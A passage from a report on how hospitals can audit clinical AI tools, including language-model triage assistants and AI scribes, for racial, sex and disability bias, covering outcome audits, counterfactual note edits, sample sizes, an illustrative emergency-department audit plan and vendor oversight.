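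However, evidence for a formula does not automatically support a language model's adjustment. The 3 points apply to a formula with a fixed list of other predictors. A language model may already have raised its estimate because of the patient's neighborhood or insurance, in which case adding 3 points for race would count the same risk twice.

People who judge a model only by outcomes would have to follow a large group of similar patients for three years before they could score this output. The model would pass if 31% of the Black patients given this estimate had an event, and 28% of the White patients given theirs, because its estimates would have been accurate. If only 25% of the Black patients had one, it would fail for exaggerating their risk. This approach can catch errors that a ban on using race would hide. Ahsan and Wallace warn, for example, that forcing a model to say "yes" equally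 often for each race can make it ignore relevant clinical facts. But the developer may update the software long before the three years are over, and accurate predictions do not guarantee that the referrals helped anyone.

Excluding race is the best default for a language model, even in a hospital that accepts race in some formulas. A formula's developers can state and test how much weight race has, but the weight a language model gives it may change with the wording of the prompt. US law also supports this default, since the White patient in the example loses a referral because of his race. A hospital that finds the cocaine study convincing could get legal advice on using a validated calculator that includes race, and give the language model only the result.

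## Comparing errors and outcomes across real patients

A language model can pass every test on edited cases and still serve some patients worse once a hospital uses it. The software that transcribes visits may get their words wrong, or their records may leave out facts that the model needs. An outcome audit looks for such harm by comparing a deployed tool's errors and their consequences across groups of real patients.

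### An algorithm that did not use race

The best-known outcome audit is Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues' *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). It examined commercial software that chose patients for "high-risk care management," a program that gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, US health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million people a year.

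The software gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims. Patients in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors decided about others who scored above the 55th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital, linked them to the patients' medical records, and compared people with the same score. If the score measured need equally well for both groups, then

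E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

where R is the risk score, H is a measure of the patient's health, and E is the average. The two sides did not match. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients with the same score also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anemia.

The researchers simulated a correction to estimate how many places in the program this affected. They replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the Black and White patients near the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

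The algorithm's inputs were age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, but not race. The problem was that the developer had trained it to predict the next year's medical spending as a stand-in for need. It predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients, but it underestimated Black patients' need relative to White patients' because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. This gap was probably due to barriers to getting care and worse experiences with doctors.

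A list of the algorithm's inputs would not have revealed this, because it included age and sex but not race. An auditor running a counterfactual test would have had no race variable to change. Even an auditor who checked the algorithm's accuracy by race would have found little wrong if they compared its scores with costs.

The 46.5% figure probably overstates what a better algorithm could achieve, because the simulation used illnesses doctors had already recorded rather than predictions. The researchers also trained new algorithms, again without race as an input. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic illness.

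The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a mixture of health and cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the article appeared, the researchers and the manufacturer were still developing an improved version for release, so these figures come from testing the change, not from using it in patients' care.

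### Running the same kind of audit on a language model

To make this comparison, a hospital needs the model's outputs, a record of what happened to each patient afterward, and each patient's race, sex, age and disability status. Risk scores are easy to save, but a language model's drafts may disappear once a clinician edits them. The hospital should therefore log the prompt, the model version, the original output and the clinician's final text.

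*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) shows that logging at this scale is feasible. It assembled 146,681 sets, each containing a patient's message, the AI draft and the clinician's reply, from about three months at Stanford Health Care. The fields it kept for analysis did not include the patient's race, sex, age or disability, so an outcome audit would have to link the messages to patients' records.

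The right measures depend on the tool:

| Tool | Missed cases | False alarms | Clinicians' changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage assistant | Patients rated non-urgent who soon needed intensive care | Patients rated urgent who needed no urgent care | How often nurses raised or lowered the level |
| Diagnostic assistant | Diseases found later that the model did not suggest | Suggested diseases that tests ruled out | How often doctors rejected a suggestion |
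| Visit notes | Symptoms in the recording but not the note | Findings in the note that nobody mentioned | How much text doctors rewrote |
| Message drafts | Danger signs that the draft did not address | Unnecessary advice to come in | How often staff discarded the draft |

For tools that write text, the auditor should also compare length and tone. The comparison should cover visits of similar length and complexity, because a shorter note is not necessarily worse. Comparing tone requires a large sample. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, the source of HealthDay's figure of 0.82%, covered 13 million notes. At that rate, 500 notes would include about four with terms that undermine the patient's credibility. Auditors should count respectful language too. In *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, Black patients' notes were more likely to contain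 stigmatizing language. After adjustment for clinical risks, they were also more likely to contain language respecting the patient's preferences.

A tool can have the same error rates in two groups while its flags are correct more often in one of them. Suppose 20% of older patients and 10% of younger ones need urgent care. A triage model catches 80% of the urgent cases in each group and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Among flagged patients, 67% of the older ones need urgent care, but only 47% of the younger ones do. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* explains that a tool generally cannot equalize both the error rates and how often its flags are correct unless it makes no errors or the groups have the same rate of need. The hospital should decide beforehand which matters more. In triage, it is probably the rate of missed cases, since a patient who waits too long may die.

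An outcome audit can show that a group fares worse, but it can't identify the cue responsible. If a model misses 8% of urgent cases among Black patients and 5% among White patients, the cause could be a name, a nurse's wording, a shorter history or a different mix of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues found the cause of the disparity they studied because they knew what the algorithm was trained to predict and could train alternatives. A hospital can't retrain a commercial language model, but it can rerun the missed cases from its log, changing one cue at a time. If none of the changes corrects the answers, the notes may have lacked information the model needed.

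### What studies of deployed systems have found

Research on AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded visits, covers many patients but rarely compares groups. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 50,123 visits in a large US hospital system. Doctors reported wrong drug names and doses, invented diagnoses, and statements attributed to the wrong person. The study did not report results by patient group.

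It also shows why complaints are a poor substitute for an audit. Doctors left written feedback on only 0.93% of visits, 415 of the 470 doctors left none, and one doctor wrote 151 of the 467 comments. A hospital that relied on complaints would learn mostly about the patients of a few doctors. Reviewing a random sample of notes from each group would avoid this problem.

*Ambient scribe in general practice* found no differences by patients' age, background or education, but the scribe wrote worse summaries for patients who switched languages during the visit. Language is not itself a protected attribute, but it is closely tied to national origin.

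Speech recognition has a longer record of unequal errors. *Beyond Time Saved*, a commentary on nursing scribes, describes a test of four systems on conversations between US home care nurses and their patients. All four made significantly more errors for Black patients. The gaps were largest in emotional and social language, which nurses use to judge how a patient is coping. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025) cites a clinical study from the same year that found higher error rates for speakers born outside Germany.

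By contrast, *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* found no significant effect of accent on a scribe's notes. The two kinds of result are compatible, because a summary can be correct even if the software misheard several words. The accent test also used simulated consultations based on only five scenarios, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The paper's findings on disability are more worrying, because recognition was nearly perfect for recordings of people with cleft palate but much worse for those with a phonological impairment, which disrupts the pattern of speech sounds. An audit that pooled all speech disabilities could hide that difference.

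Interpreters add another source of error. In simulated visits, *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found that more than half of the interpreters' scripted mistakes reached the notes of two vendors' scribes. Mistakes in conveying the patient's words reached the notes more often than mistakes in conveying the clinician's. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians blamed some errors on accents. They also described drafts that attributed words to the wrong speaker when an interpreter or relative was in the room, including one that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's.

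Studies of AI-drafted replies to patients have mostly measured whether clinicians use the drafts, and rates of use vary widely. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* found that staff at a New York health system used 19.4% of drafts, while *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reported that clinicians used them for 58% of messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* includes a review of 35 studies, which found that clinicians in live pilots edited nearly every draft they sent.

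These edits can create or hide differences between groups, so the auditor should compare groups twice, once on the model's output and once on what the patient received. If nurses fix poor drafts for English speakers but send poor drafts to Spanish speakers unchanged, the hospital treats the two groups differently even though the model did not. Staff may also correct a biased model's drafts, so that the bias reaches patients only when a busy night shift leaves no time for corrections.

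Clinicians' review may correct less than hospitals hope. In Obermeyer and colleagues' study, where doctors had the patients' records, Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the care program. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, so the doctors barely changed the result. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic illness would have produced 26.9%.

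The evidence on triage is thinnest. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) looked for prospective studies of triage tools used by real primary care patients. Of 2,209 records, only four studies were eligible, all of rule-based tools rather than language models. None of the four compared accuracy between demographic groups, although two had enough data to do so, and none recorded disability. Overall safety figures can't fill this gap, because a tool that was safe for 97% of patients could still be safe for only 70% of a group that made up 5% of them.

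### Missing groups and missing outcomes

Hospitals often lack the demographic data needed to compare groups of patients. In *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes*, a survey of 2,202 patients at Stanford, the records listed race as "other" or unknown for 10.9% and as missing or declined for another 2.2%. Wrong entries can also hide part of a gap. Suppose a model makes errors for 15% of Black patients and 10% of White patients. If a fifth of the patients recorded as Black are White, and a twentieth of those recorded as White are Black, the measured gap will be 3.75 percentage points instead of 5.

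A hospital can estimate a patient's race from their name and address when the record lacks it, but the estimates are often wrong. In Dasanaike's voter-file study, the standard method was right 68.2% of the time. Its errors are unlikely to be random, since a Black patient with a common English surname in a mostly White suburb is easy to misclassify. The people it identifies correctly may be poorer or have more distinctive names than others in their racial group. If the language model responds to names, an audit based on these estimates could exaggerate the gap between racial groups. Asking patients their race is better, and estimates are safer for comparing large groups than for recording an individual's race.

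Names and addresses reveal almost nothing about disability. Diagnosis codes help, but a code for multiple sclerosis doesn't show whether the patient can walk. An auditor could combine diagnoses with equipment orders, interpreter bookings and accommodation requests, then ask a sample of patients whether they have been classified correctly. This will still miss people whose disability isn't recorded, and they may be the ones most harmed by a model that overlooks their needs.

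Outcomes are harder to recover than group labels, because a hospital usually discovers a missed disease only if someone tests for it later. If doctors test one group less often, the model will therefore look more accurate for that group.

Using later care as the outcome creates a similar problem. One of the four studies in Alamoudi and colleagues' review checked a COVID-19 tool's advice against patients' emergency visits over the next 48 hours. The study found that 53% of the patients the tool rated as emergencies made no such visit. Some of those ratings were probably false alarms, but other patients may have needed care and lacked a car, time off work or money for the bill. Counting every case as a false alarm would repeat the mistake of treating health care use as a measure of need.

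A hospital can reduce this bias by adding deaths to its outcome data, since public records often include them even if the patient never returned. It can also call a random sample of patients the model rated low risk, or have clinicians review their charts without seeing the model's answer. The sample should include enough people from each group, because routine records are most likely to miss harm among patients who drop out of care.

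Small groups limit the audit even when the data are perfect. With 150 patients and a 10% error rate, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 150) = 0.048

or about 5 percentage points either way. The Stanford survey had only 90 Black patients, which would make the margin about 6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 15%, an auditor needs roughly 680 patients in each group. A hospital can collect data for longer or pool results with other hospitals, but the model may change in the meantime, and a pooled result could hide a problem at one site.

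### Comparing the model with the people it assists

A gap between groups does not by itself show that the model made care less equal. Suppose nurses working alone miss 10% of urgent cases among Black patients and 7% among White patients, and with the model's help they miss 6% and 5%. The remaining gap deserves attention, but withdrawing the model would harm both groups, and Black patients most. If nurses working alone had missed only 4% in each group, the same results with the model would be a reason to withdraw it.

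Disparities in care given by humans vary by task. *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language* (Rotenstein, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) covered 341,836 patients who wrote to their primary care doctors. Black and Hispanic patients were less likely than White patients to get a reply within one business day, and Spanish speakers were less likely than English speakers. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* covered behavioral health visits and found that staff gave too low a priority in 8.3% of visits by Black children and 8.5% of visits by White children. The rate was 10.4% for families who preferred Spanish and 8.3% for those who preferred English, a difference that a check of race alone would have missed.

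Comparing visits with and without AI during the same period can mislead, because clinicians choose when to use it. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, doctors used a scribe in 18.2% of emergency visits, and those patients were younger than the rest. Random assignment avoids this problem. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial in Kenya that randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without a language model and counted treatment failures among 9,691 patients. A hospital that introduced its software this way could compare the gap in outcomes between men and women, or any other groups, with and without the software.

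Researchers can also estimate human bias from old records. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases*, trained a language model to imitate triage nurses at Bordeaux University Hospital, using half of 144,888 past visits for training and the other half for testing. A second model rewrote each test record to change the patient's sex, and the researchers compared the triage levels that the first model assigned to the two versions. The level changed in 8.4% of pairs.

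In Bordeaux, the researchers reported that the female version was 2.1 percentage points more likely to get a less urgent level. Repeating the test with records from Boston gave 4.4 points. Both figures look about twice as large as they should be. For Bordeaux, the researchers added the net shifts among patients who were originally men (1.3 points) and originally women (0.8 points). Each shift already compares the female version with the male version, so the two should be averaged. That gives a net difference of about 1.1 points in Bordeaux and 2.2 in Boston, which matches the average differences in triage level they also reported (0.011 and 0.022 of a level). Their estimate of roughly 220,000 extra low-priority ratings for French women each year would also fall by about half.

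The model imitated the nurses' decisions imperfectly, scoring 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and it had no access to a patient's visible distress or voice. Its original training on general text might also have introduced bias. To check, the researchers trained a smaller model only on Bordeaux records. That model showed a similar pattern on one measure of the sex difference and a weaker one on the other, so the nurses' decisions probably explain much of the effect but perhaps not all of it. The method also can't determine which triage level was right.

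Even so, the estimate helps in judging a clinical model. In Young and Matthews' triage audit, which also used Boston records, DeepSeek's net difference was 4.4 points against women, about twice the corrected figure for the imitation of Boston's nurses. Gemini's was 1.7, slightly below that figure. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different cases and edits. A hospital could make a more precise one by running its own model and an imitation of its own nurses on the same pairs of records.

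## What hospitals do now, and an audit they could run

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI check at least some of it for bias, but the national surveys don't yet show whether hospitals check their language models. Industry groups recommend bias checks but don't specify how to run them. A hospital could still build a workable audit from methods that researchers have tried, with roughly ten weeks of one person's work.

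### Who checks for bias

In January 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. According to Healthcare Dive, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested for bias. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal report by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), helps explain the 44%. In 2023, 44% of hospitals with predictive AI had checked all or most of their models for bias, and another 29% had checked some or a few. By 2024 the shares were 57% and 17%, and another 21% didn't know. Hospitals were checking more of their models, but the share that checked any had risen only from 73% to 74%.

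These are the hospitals' own reports, and a hospital that once compared error rates for men and women could count itself as having checked. Many hospitals also said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive models. In 2024, 66% named an AI committee, 60% named department leaders and 41% named IT staff.

Chang and colleagues found that larger hospitals and members of hospital systems were more likely to test for accuracy and bias locally. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that built their own models or had higher profit margins also tested more often. Nong's team suggested that other hospitals might skip testing because of its cost, because they lack technical staff or because they believe nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals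 don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

Language models could make this gap more serious. Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, were 8 percentage points less likely than comparable hospitals to use predictive AI in 2025, but not detectably less likely to use generative AI. So hospitals with little experience testing predictive models are adopting language models too. Everson and colleagues found that in 2024, 28% of the hospitals that did not routinely evaluate their predictive models already had generative AI in their electronic records.

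Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* describes a 2025 survey of health systems' finance chiefs in which 70% reported having some process for governing AI, up from 41% a year earlier. Only half said they had enough resources to implement AI tools.

### Current guidance and what vendors disclose

In 2025, the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and clinician group, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. The guidance covers seven areas, from governance to staff training. It advises hospitals to ask vendors how they evaluated bias and in which populations, to check for bias on local data before and after deployment, and to monitor tools more often the closer they are to decisions about patients. A vendor's update may call for an unscheduled check.

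The guidance does not specify a test, a sample size or an acceptable difference. It recommends that hospitals reserve a right to audit vendors, but only for compliance with the data use agreement. A hospital that wants to test a vendor's model for bias needs a separate clause. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) includes sample contract language and a checklist to use before buying.

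CHAI followed with governance playbooks in May 2026, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification about a week later. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* explains that the certification covers how a hospital manages AI and does not validate any product. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital group, announced in July that it was the first to earn it. Its patients can infer that the group has a process for finding bias, but not that its triage software is unbiased.

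After December 28, when the federal model card requirement ends, hospitals will depend more on what vendors choose to disclose. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest that hospitals ask vendors for a voluntary card, such as CHAI's own. A card can include the vendor's test results, but it can't cover the prompts and documents that a hospital adds later.

### Preparing the audit

Suppose a hospital emergency department that sees 40,000 patients a year wants to introduce a triage assistant. The software sends the nurse's intake note to a commercial language model, which suggests a triage level from 1 (resuscitation) to 5 (non-urgent). The nurse then assigns the final level. All hours and results given for this invented hospital are illustrative.

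| Stage | Who does the work | Staff hours (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Register the tool and question the vendor | Compliance officer, IT analyst | 20 |
| Fix the configuration and set up a test copy | IT analyst | 30 |
| Choose, edit and check 1,200 cases | Triage nurses, data analyst | 160 |
| Run the tests and analyze the answers | Data analyst | 40 |
| Judge the differences | Four clinicians | 32 |
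| Run an eight-week silent pilot | Data analyst, chart reviewers | 100 |
| **Total** | | **382** |

The compliance officer starts by entering the assistant in a register of the hospital's AI tools, along with the person responsible for it, the patients it affects and the decisions it informs. The 2025 letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights suggested keeping such a register. The officer then asks the vendor:

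- Which model and version does the product use, and how much notice will customers get before either changes?
- What instructions does the product add to the note, and which fields does it copy from the patient's record?
- Which patient groups did the vendor test, on how many cases, and how often did answers change when it reran identical prompts?
- Can the hospital run its own test cases, keep the logs, and forbid the vendor to train on them?

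In this example, the vendor replies that the software copies age and sex, but not race, into every prompt. Two of the assistant's inputs measure protected attributes, so the hospital's specific duties under 92.210 apply.

Next, the IT analyst records the deployed configuration and sets up an identical test copy. Results from the model's public chat page might not apply to the deployed version, though they would be easier to get. In their pain audit, Young and Matthews found that the same White male reference patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and how they ran it.

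The audit should measure a decision that matters to patients. At this hospital, patients at levels 1 and 2 get a bed immediately and the rest usually wait, so the analyst counts how often the model's answer crosses the line between levels 2 and 3. A difference between levels 4 and 5 would matter much less. The nurses pick 1,200 past visits that staff rated 2 or 3 and that could reasonably have been given either rating. Checking each case for five minutes takes 100 hours, more than any other part of the audit.

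The hospital plans seven comparisons, covering stated labels and indirect cues. Correcting for seven comparisons lowers the significance threshold for each from 5% to about 0.7%, which raises the 2.80 in the formula for the minimum detectable effect to 3.53. If 12% of pairs flip, the smallest net difference the audit would usually detect is

3.53 × 0.346 / √1,200 = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. To measure the noise floor, the analyst runs both versions of every case twice. That comes to 33,600 answers.

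Before anyone sees the results, the hospital's AI committee writes down what it will do with them. A comparison fails if the difference is statistically significant after correction and clinicians can't justify it. It passes if clinicians can justify the difference, or if the margin of error rules out a disadvantage of 3 percentage points or more. Any other comparison needs more cases. A 3-point difference would send 30 of every 1,000 borderline patients to the waiting room instead of a bed. Another hospital could reasonably choose a stricter limit, particularly if its waits are long.

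### Results and clinical review

The net differences below are in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

| Change to the note | Pairs that flipped | Noise floor | Net difference (illustrative) | Can clinicians justify it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "White" to "Black" | 9.0% | 8.8% | 0.3 ± 1.7 less urgent | No | Pass |
| Typically White name to typically Black name | 9.2% | 8.9% | 0.8 ± 1.7 less urgent | No | Pass |
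| "Man" to "woman" | 9.3% | 8.9% | 1.2 ± 1.7 less urgent | No | Pass |
| "Wears reading glasses" to "uses a wheelchair" | 9.8% | 9.0% | 2.0 ± 1.8 less urgent | No | More cases |
| "Reports" to "claims" | 12.5% | 9.0% | 4.8 ± 2.0 less urgent | No | Fail |
| "Seasonal allergies" to "panic disorder" in the history | 13.5% | 9.1% | 6.0 ± 2.1 less urgent | Rarely | Fail |
| Age 50 to age 75 | 18.0% | 9.0% | 14.0 ± 2.3 more urgent | Mostly | Pass |

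A hospital that tested only stated race and sex would have approved this model. The wheelchair result would be significant in a single test but not after correction for seven tests. The hospital would need about 1,900 new cases to have an 80% chance of confirming a real 2-point difference.

Two emergency physicians, a triage nurse and a specialist in disability care judge the differences. They rate whether each change *should* matter before they see how the model responded, then read cases in which the change affected its answer. Most flips are random. The answer flipped in 150 of the 1,200 pairs that tested the word "claims", but about 108 would flip on a rerun with no change in wording. The analyst reruns those 150 cases ten times in each version and gives the clinicians only the ones in which the difference persists.

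The panel also reads some of the cases behind the age result, because a difference that is justified on average can still be wrong in particular cases. A fever may well be more urgent at 75 than at 50, but a cut finger usually isn't.

### The pilot and after

Once the failures are fixed, the hospital runs the assistant silently for eight weeks. The assistant suggests a level for every real patient, but nobody treating the patient sees it. This reveals problems that edited cases can miss, such as notes in which an interpreter's words confuse the model.

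The pilot is too short to find moderate differences in missed emergencies. About 6,150 patients arrive in eight weeks. If 18% are Black and a tenth of those need urgent care, the hospital can test the model on only about 110 Black patients who need urgent care. If the model misses 10% of them, the margin of error is nearly 6 points either way. Distinguishing a 10% miss rate from a 15% one requires roughly 680 urgent cases per group. Collecting that many would take almost a year for Black patients and far longer for wheelchair users.

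The hospital therefore has to keep monitoring outcomes after the assistant goes live. Each month the analyst compares how often nurses override its suggestions for different groups, and each quarter the hospital compares missed emergencies across the same groups and reviews a random sample of charts. The committee could agree in advance to suspend the assistant if the miss rate for any group is clearly higher than it was when nurses worked alone. For small groups, it should also investigate individual serious cases without waiting for statistical significance.

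Staff need a way to report a model's suspicious suggestion as they would a medication error. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise treating biased outputs as safety events and sharing them confidentially outside the hospital. One place to report them is ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit that began accepting reports of AI errors in August (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

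The hospital reruns the full set of cases whenever the vendor changes the model or anyone changes the prompt. With the cases already prepared, a rerun might take 30 hours. The hospital can catch unannounced changes by sending the same 200 cases every week and comparing the answers with the original ones. At a noise floor of 9%, about 18 answers should differ even if nothing has changed. More than 30 differences would be very unlikely by chance and would justify asking the vendor what had changed.

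### What to do about a failed test

**Changing the prompt** is the easiest response, but it is unreliable. A short instruction usually reduced racial gaps in Ahsan and Wallace's clinical tests. However, a similar one raised a model's flip rate in Young and Matthews' triage audit, and others failed in Karvonen and Marks' hiring study when the prompts were realistic. Anti-bias prompts can also make a model overlook differences that matter. After any change to the prompt, the hospital should rerun the seven comparisons and check that the model still recognizes emergencies.

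Ordinary software could replace the word "claims" with "reports" before the note reaches the model. This would be more predictable than an instruction to the model, but it would miss other expressions of doubt, such as "insists" or "allegedly."

**Restricting the tool's use** may be a better response to the panic disorder failures if they are mostly in patients with chest pain. The hospital could turn the assistant off for everyone with chest pain. Turning it off only for patients with a psychiatric history would be hard to defend, because it would deny a disabled group a service that others get, unless nurses did at least as well for them without it.

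**Switching models** could remove the problem but introduce others. Models and settings can differ greatly in how they treat the same patient, so a replacement meant to fix a difference of a few points might change every patient's care. The hospital would need to repeat the audit and the accuracy tests before switching.

**Adding human review** may not reduce discrimination. The Office for Civil Rights' letter suggests letting qualified staff override a tool but contains no evidence that this helps. In Obermeyer and colleagues' study, doctors who could see patients' records barely corrected the algorithm's racial gap. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, warns that users may rely too much on language models because the output sounds authoritative. A nurse who reads "level 3" beside a note saying that the patient "claims" to be in pain may doubt the pain too.

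The hospital can measure whether nurses' review catches the model's errors. In a training session, it could show nurses simulated cases with some deliberately wrong suggestions and compare how often they correct those suggestions for different patient groups. It could also have nurses choose a level before they see the model's, which takes a few seconds per patient but records the nurse's own judgment.

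**Stopping** is appropriate if no fix passes the tests, or if patients have already been harmed and the hospital can't quickly remove the cause. A hospital that stops using a live tool should also review the tool's past decisions, as the Office for Civil Rights' letter suggests for tools known to pose a risk. Here, the analyst could replace "claims" with "reports" in the logged notes that contained it, rerun them, and give clinicians the charts of patients whose level changes.

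### Objections to auditing

Many hospitals will say they can't spare 382 hours. A smaller audit with 300 cases and three comparisons would cut the nurses' checking from 100 hours to 25. But it would reliably detect only differences of about 6.5 points or more, so it could easily miss the effect of "claims." A hospital with little money should probably test fewer tools and start with those that most directly affect urgent decisions. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients.

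Vendors may refuse to reveal their prompts or the name of the underlying model. The hospital can still run the audit if the vendor provides a test copy, because it only needs to send notes and read the answers. Without the withheld details, though, a failure is harder to fix, because the hospital can't tell whether the model or the vendor's instructions caused it. If a vendor refuses both disclosure and testing, the hospital has a good reason to choose another product.

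A contract can require the vendor to give notice before a model changes, but the vendor may not know when its own supplier has altered the model. The weekly check is a useful backup, although it would miss a change that affects only a few patients. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids unannounced changes, but it has to maintain the system itself.

Some lawyers worry that a written audit will become evidence against the hospital, but not auditing is risky too. According to *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026), courts can consult respected guidance when they decide what reasonable care requires, and doctors could cite the Joint Commission's guidance to argue that the responsibility was the hospital's. Courts may make allowances for a hospital with few resources. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision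 support tools, anti-discrimination compliance* (2025), a law firm's advice to clients, recommends documenting a hospital's planned and actual efforts. The hospital should involve its lawyer before testing starts and record what it does about each finding.

A model may also have seen published test cases during training and learned to answer them well. Young and Matthews wrote six new cases partly because no model could have trained on their exact text. A hospital's own notes have the same advantage unless the hospital sends them to a vendor that keeps them for training. The vendor's contract should forbid that, and replacing a quarter of the cases each year would limit the damage if the vendor did it anyway. Local notes sent one at a time through the usual software also look like ordinary work, so the model is less likely to recognize a test.

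### Shared testing for small hospitals

Palmieri and colleagues question whether thousands of hospitals should each do this work. A hospital doesn't reexamine every doctor it hires from scratch, because state licensing boards have already done part of the job, but no equivalent exists for AI. The Coalition for Health AI proposed a network of private laboratories to test algorithms for hospitals. The Biden administration supported the idea. The Trump administration opposes it because it worries that a coalition with many industry members could entrench the largest vendors and act as an unofficial regulator.

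Health organizations still want outside help. In June 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reported that the health sector had asked HHS to help evaluate AI tools. Slides on the website of CHCANYS, New York's association of community health centers, list the obstacles these clinics face, including limited IT, small compliance teams and little bargaining power with vendors. A shared center could negotiate test access once for all its members and run more cases. With 5,000 cases instead of 1,200, the same seven comparisons could detect differences of about 1.7 points.

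The political objection is partly about who runs the center. A university or a group of hospitals could run it without vendors on the board, and publishing the methods would let outsiders check the work. The center should keep some test cases private, however, so that vendors can't tune their products to them.

A shared center can't test every hospital's deployed configuration, so a small hospital could run 200 of the center's cases on its own system and count how many answers differ from the center's. At a 9% noise floor, more than 30 differences would suggest that the local prompt or settings had changed how the tool answers, and that the center's results might not apply. Local patients also write and speak in their own ways, so a hospital in a farming region might add a hundred notes from visits with Spanish or Mixtec interpreters and share them with the center for other rural hospitals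 to use.
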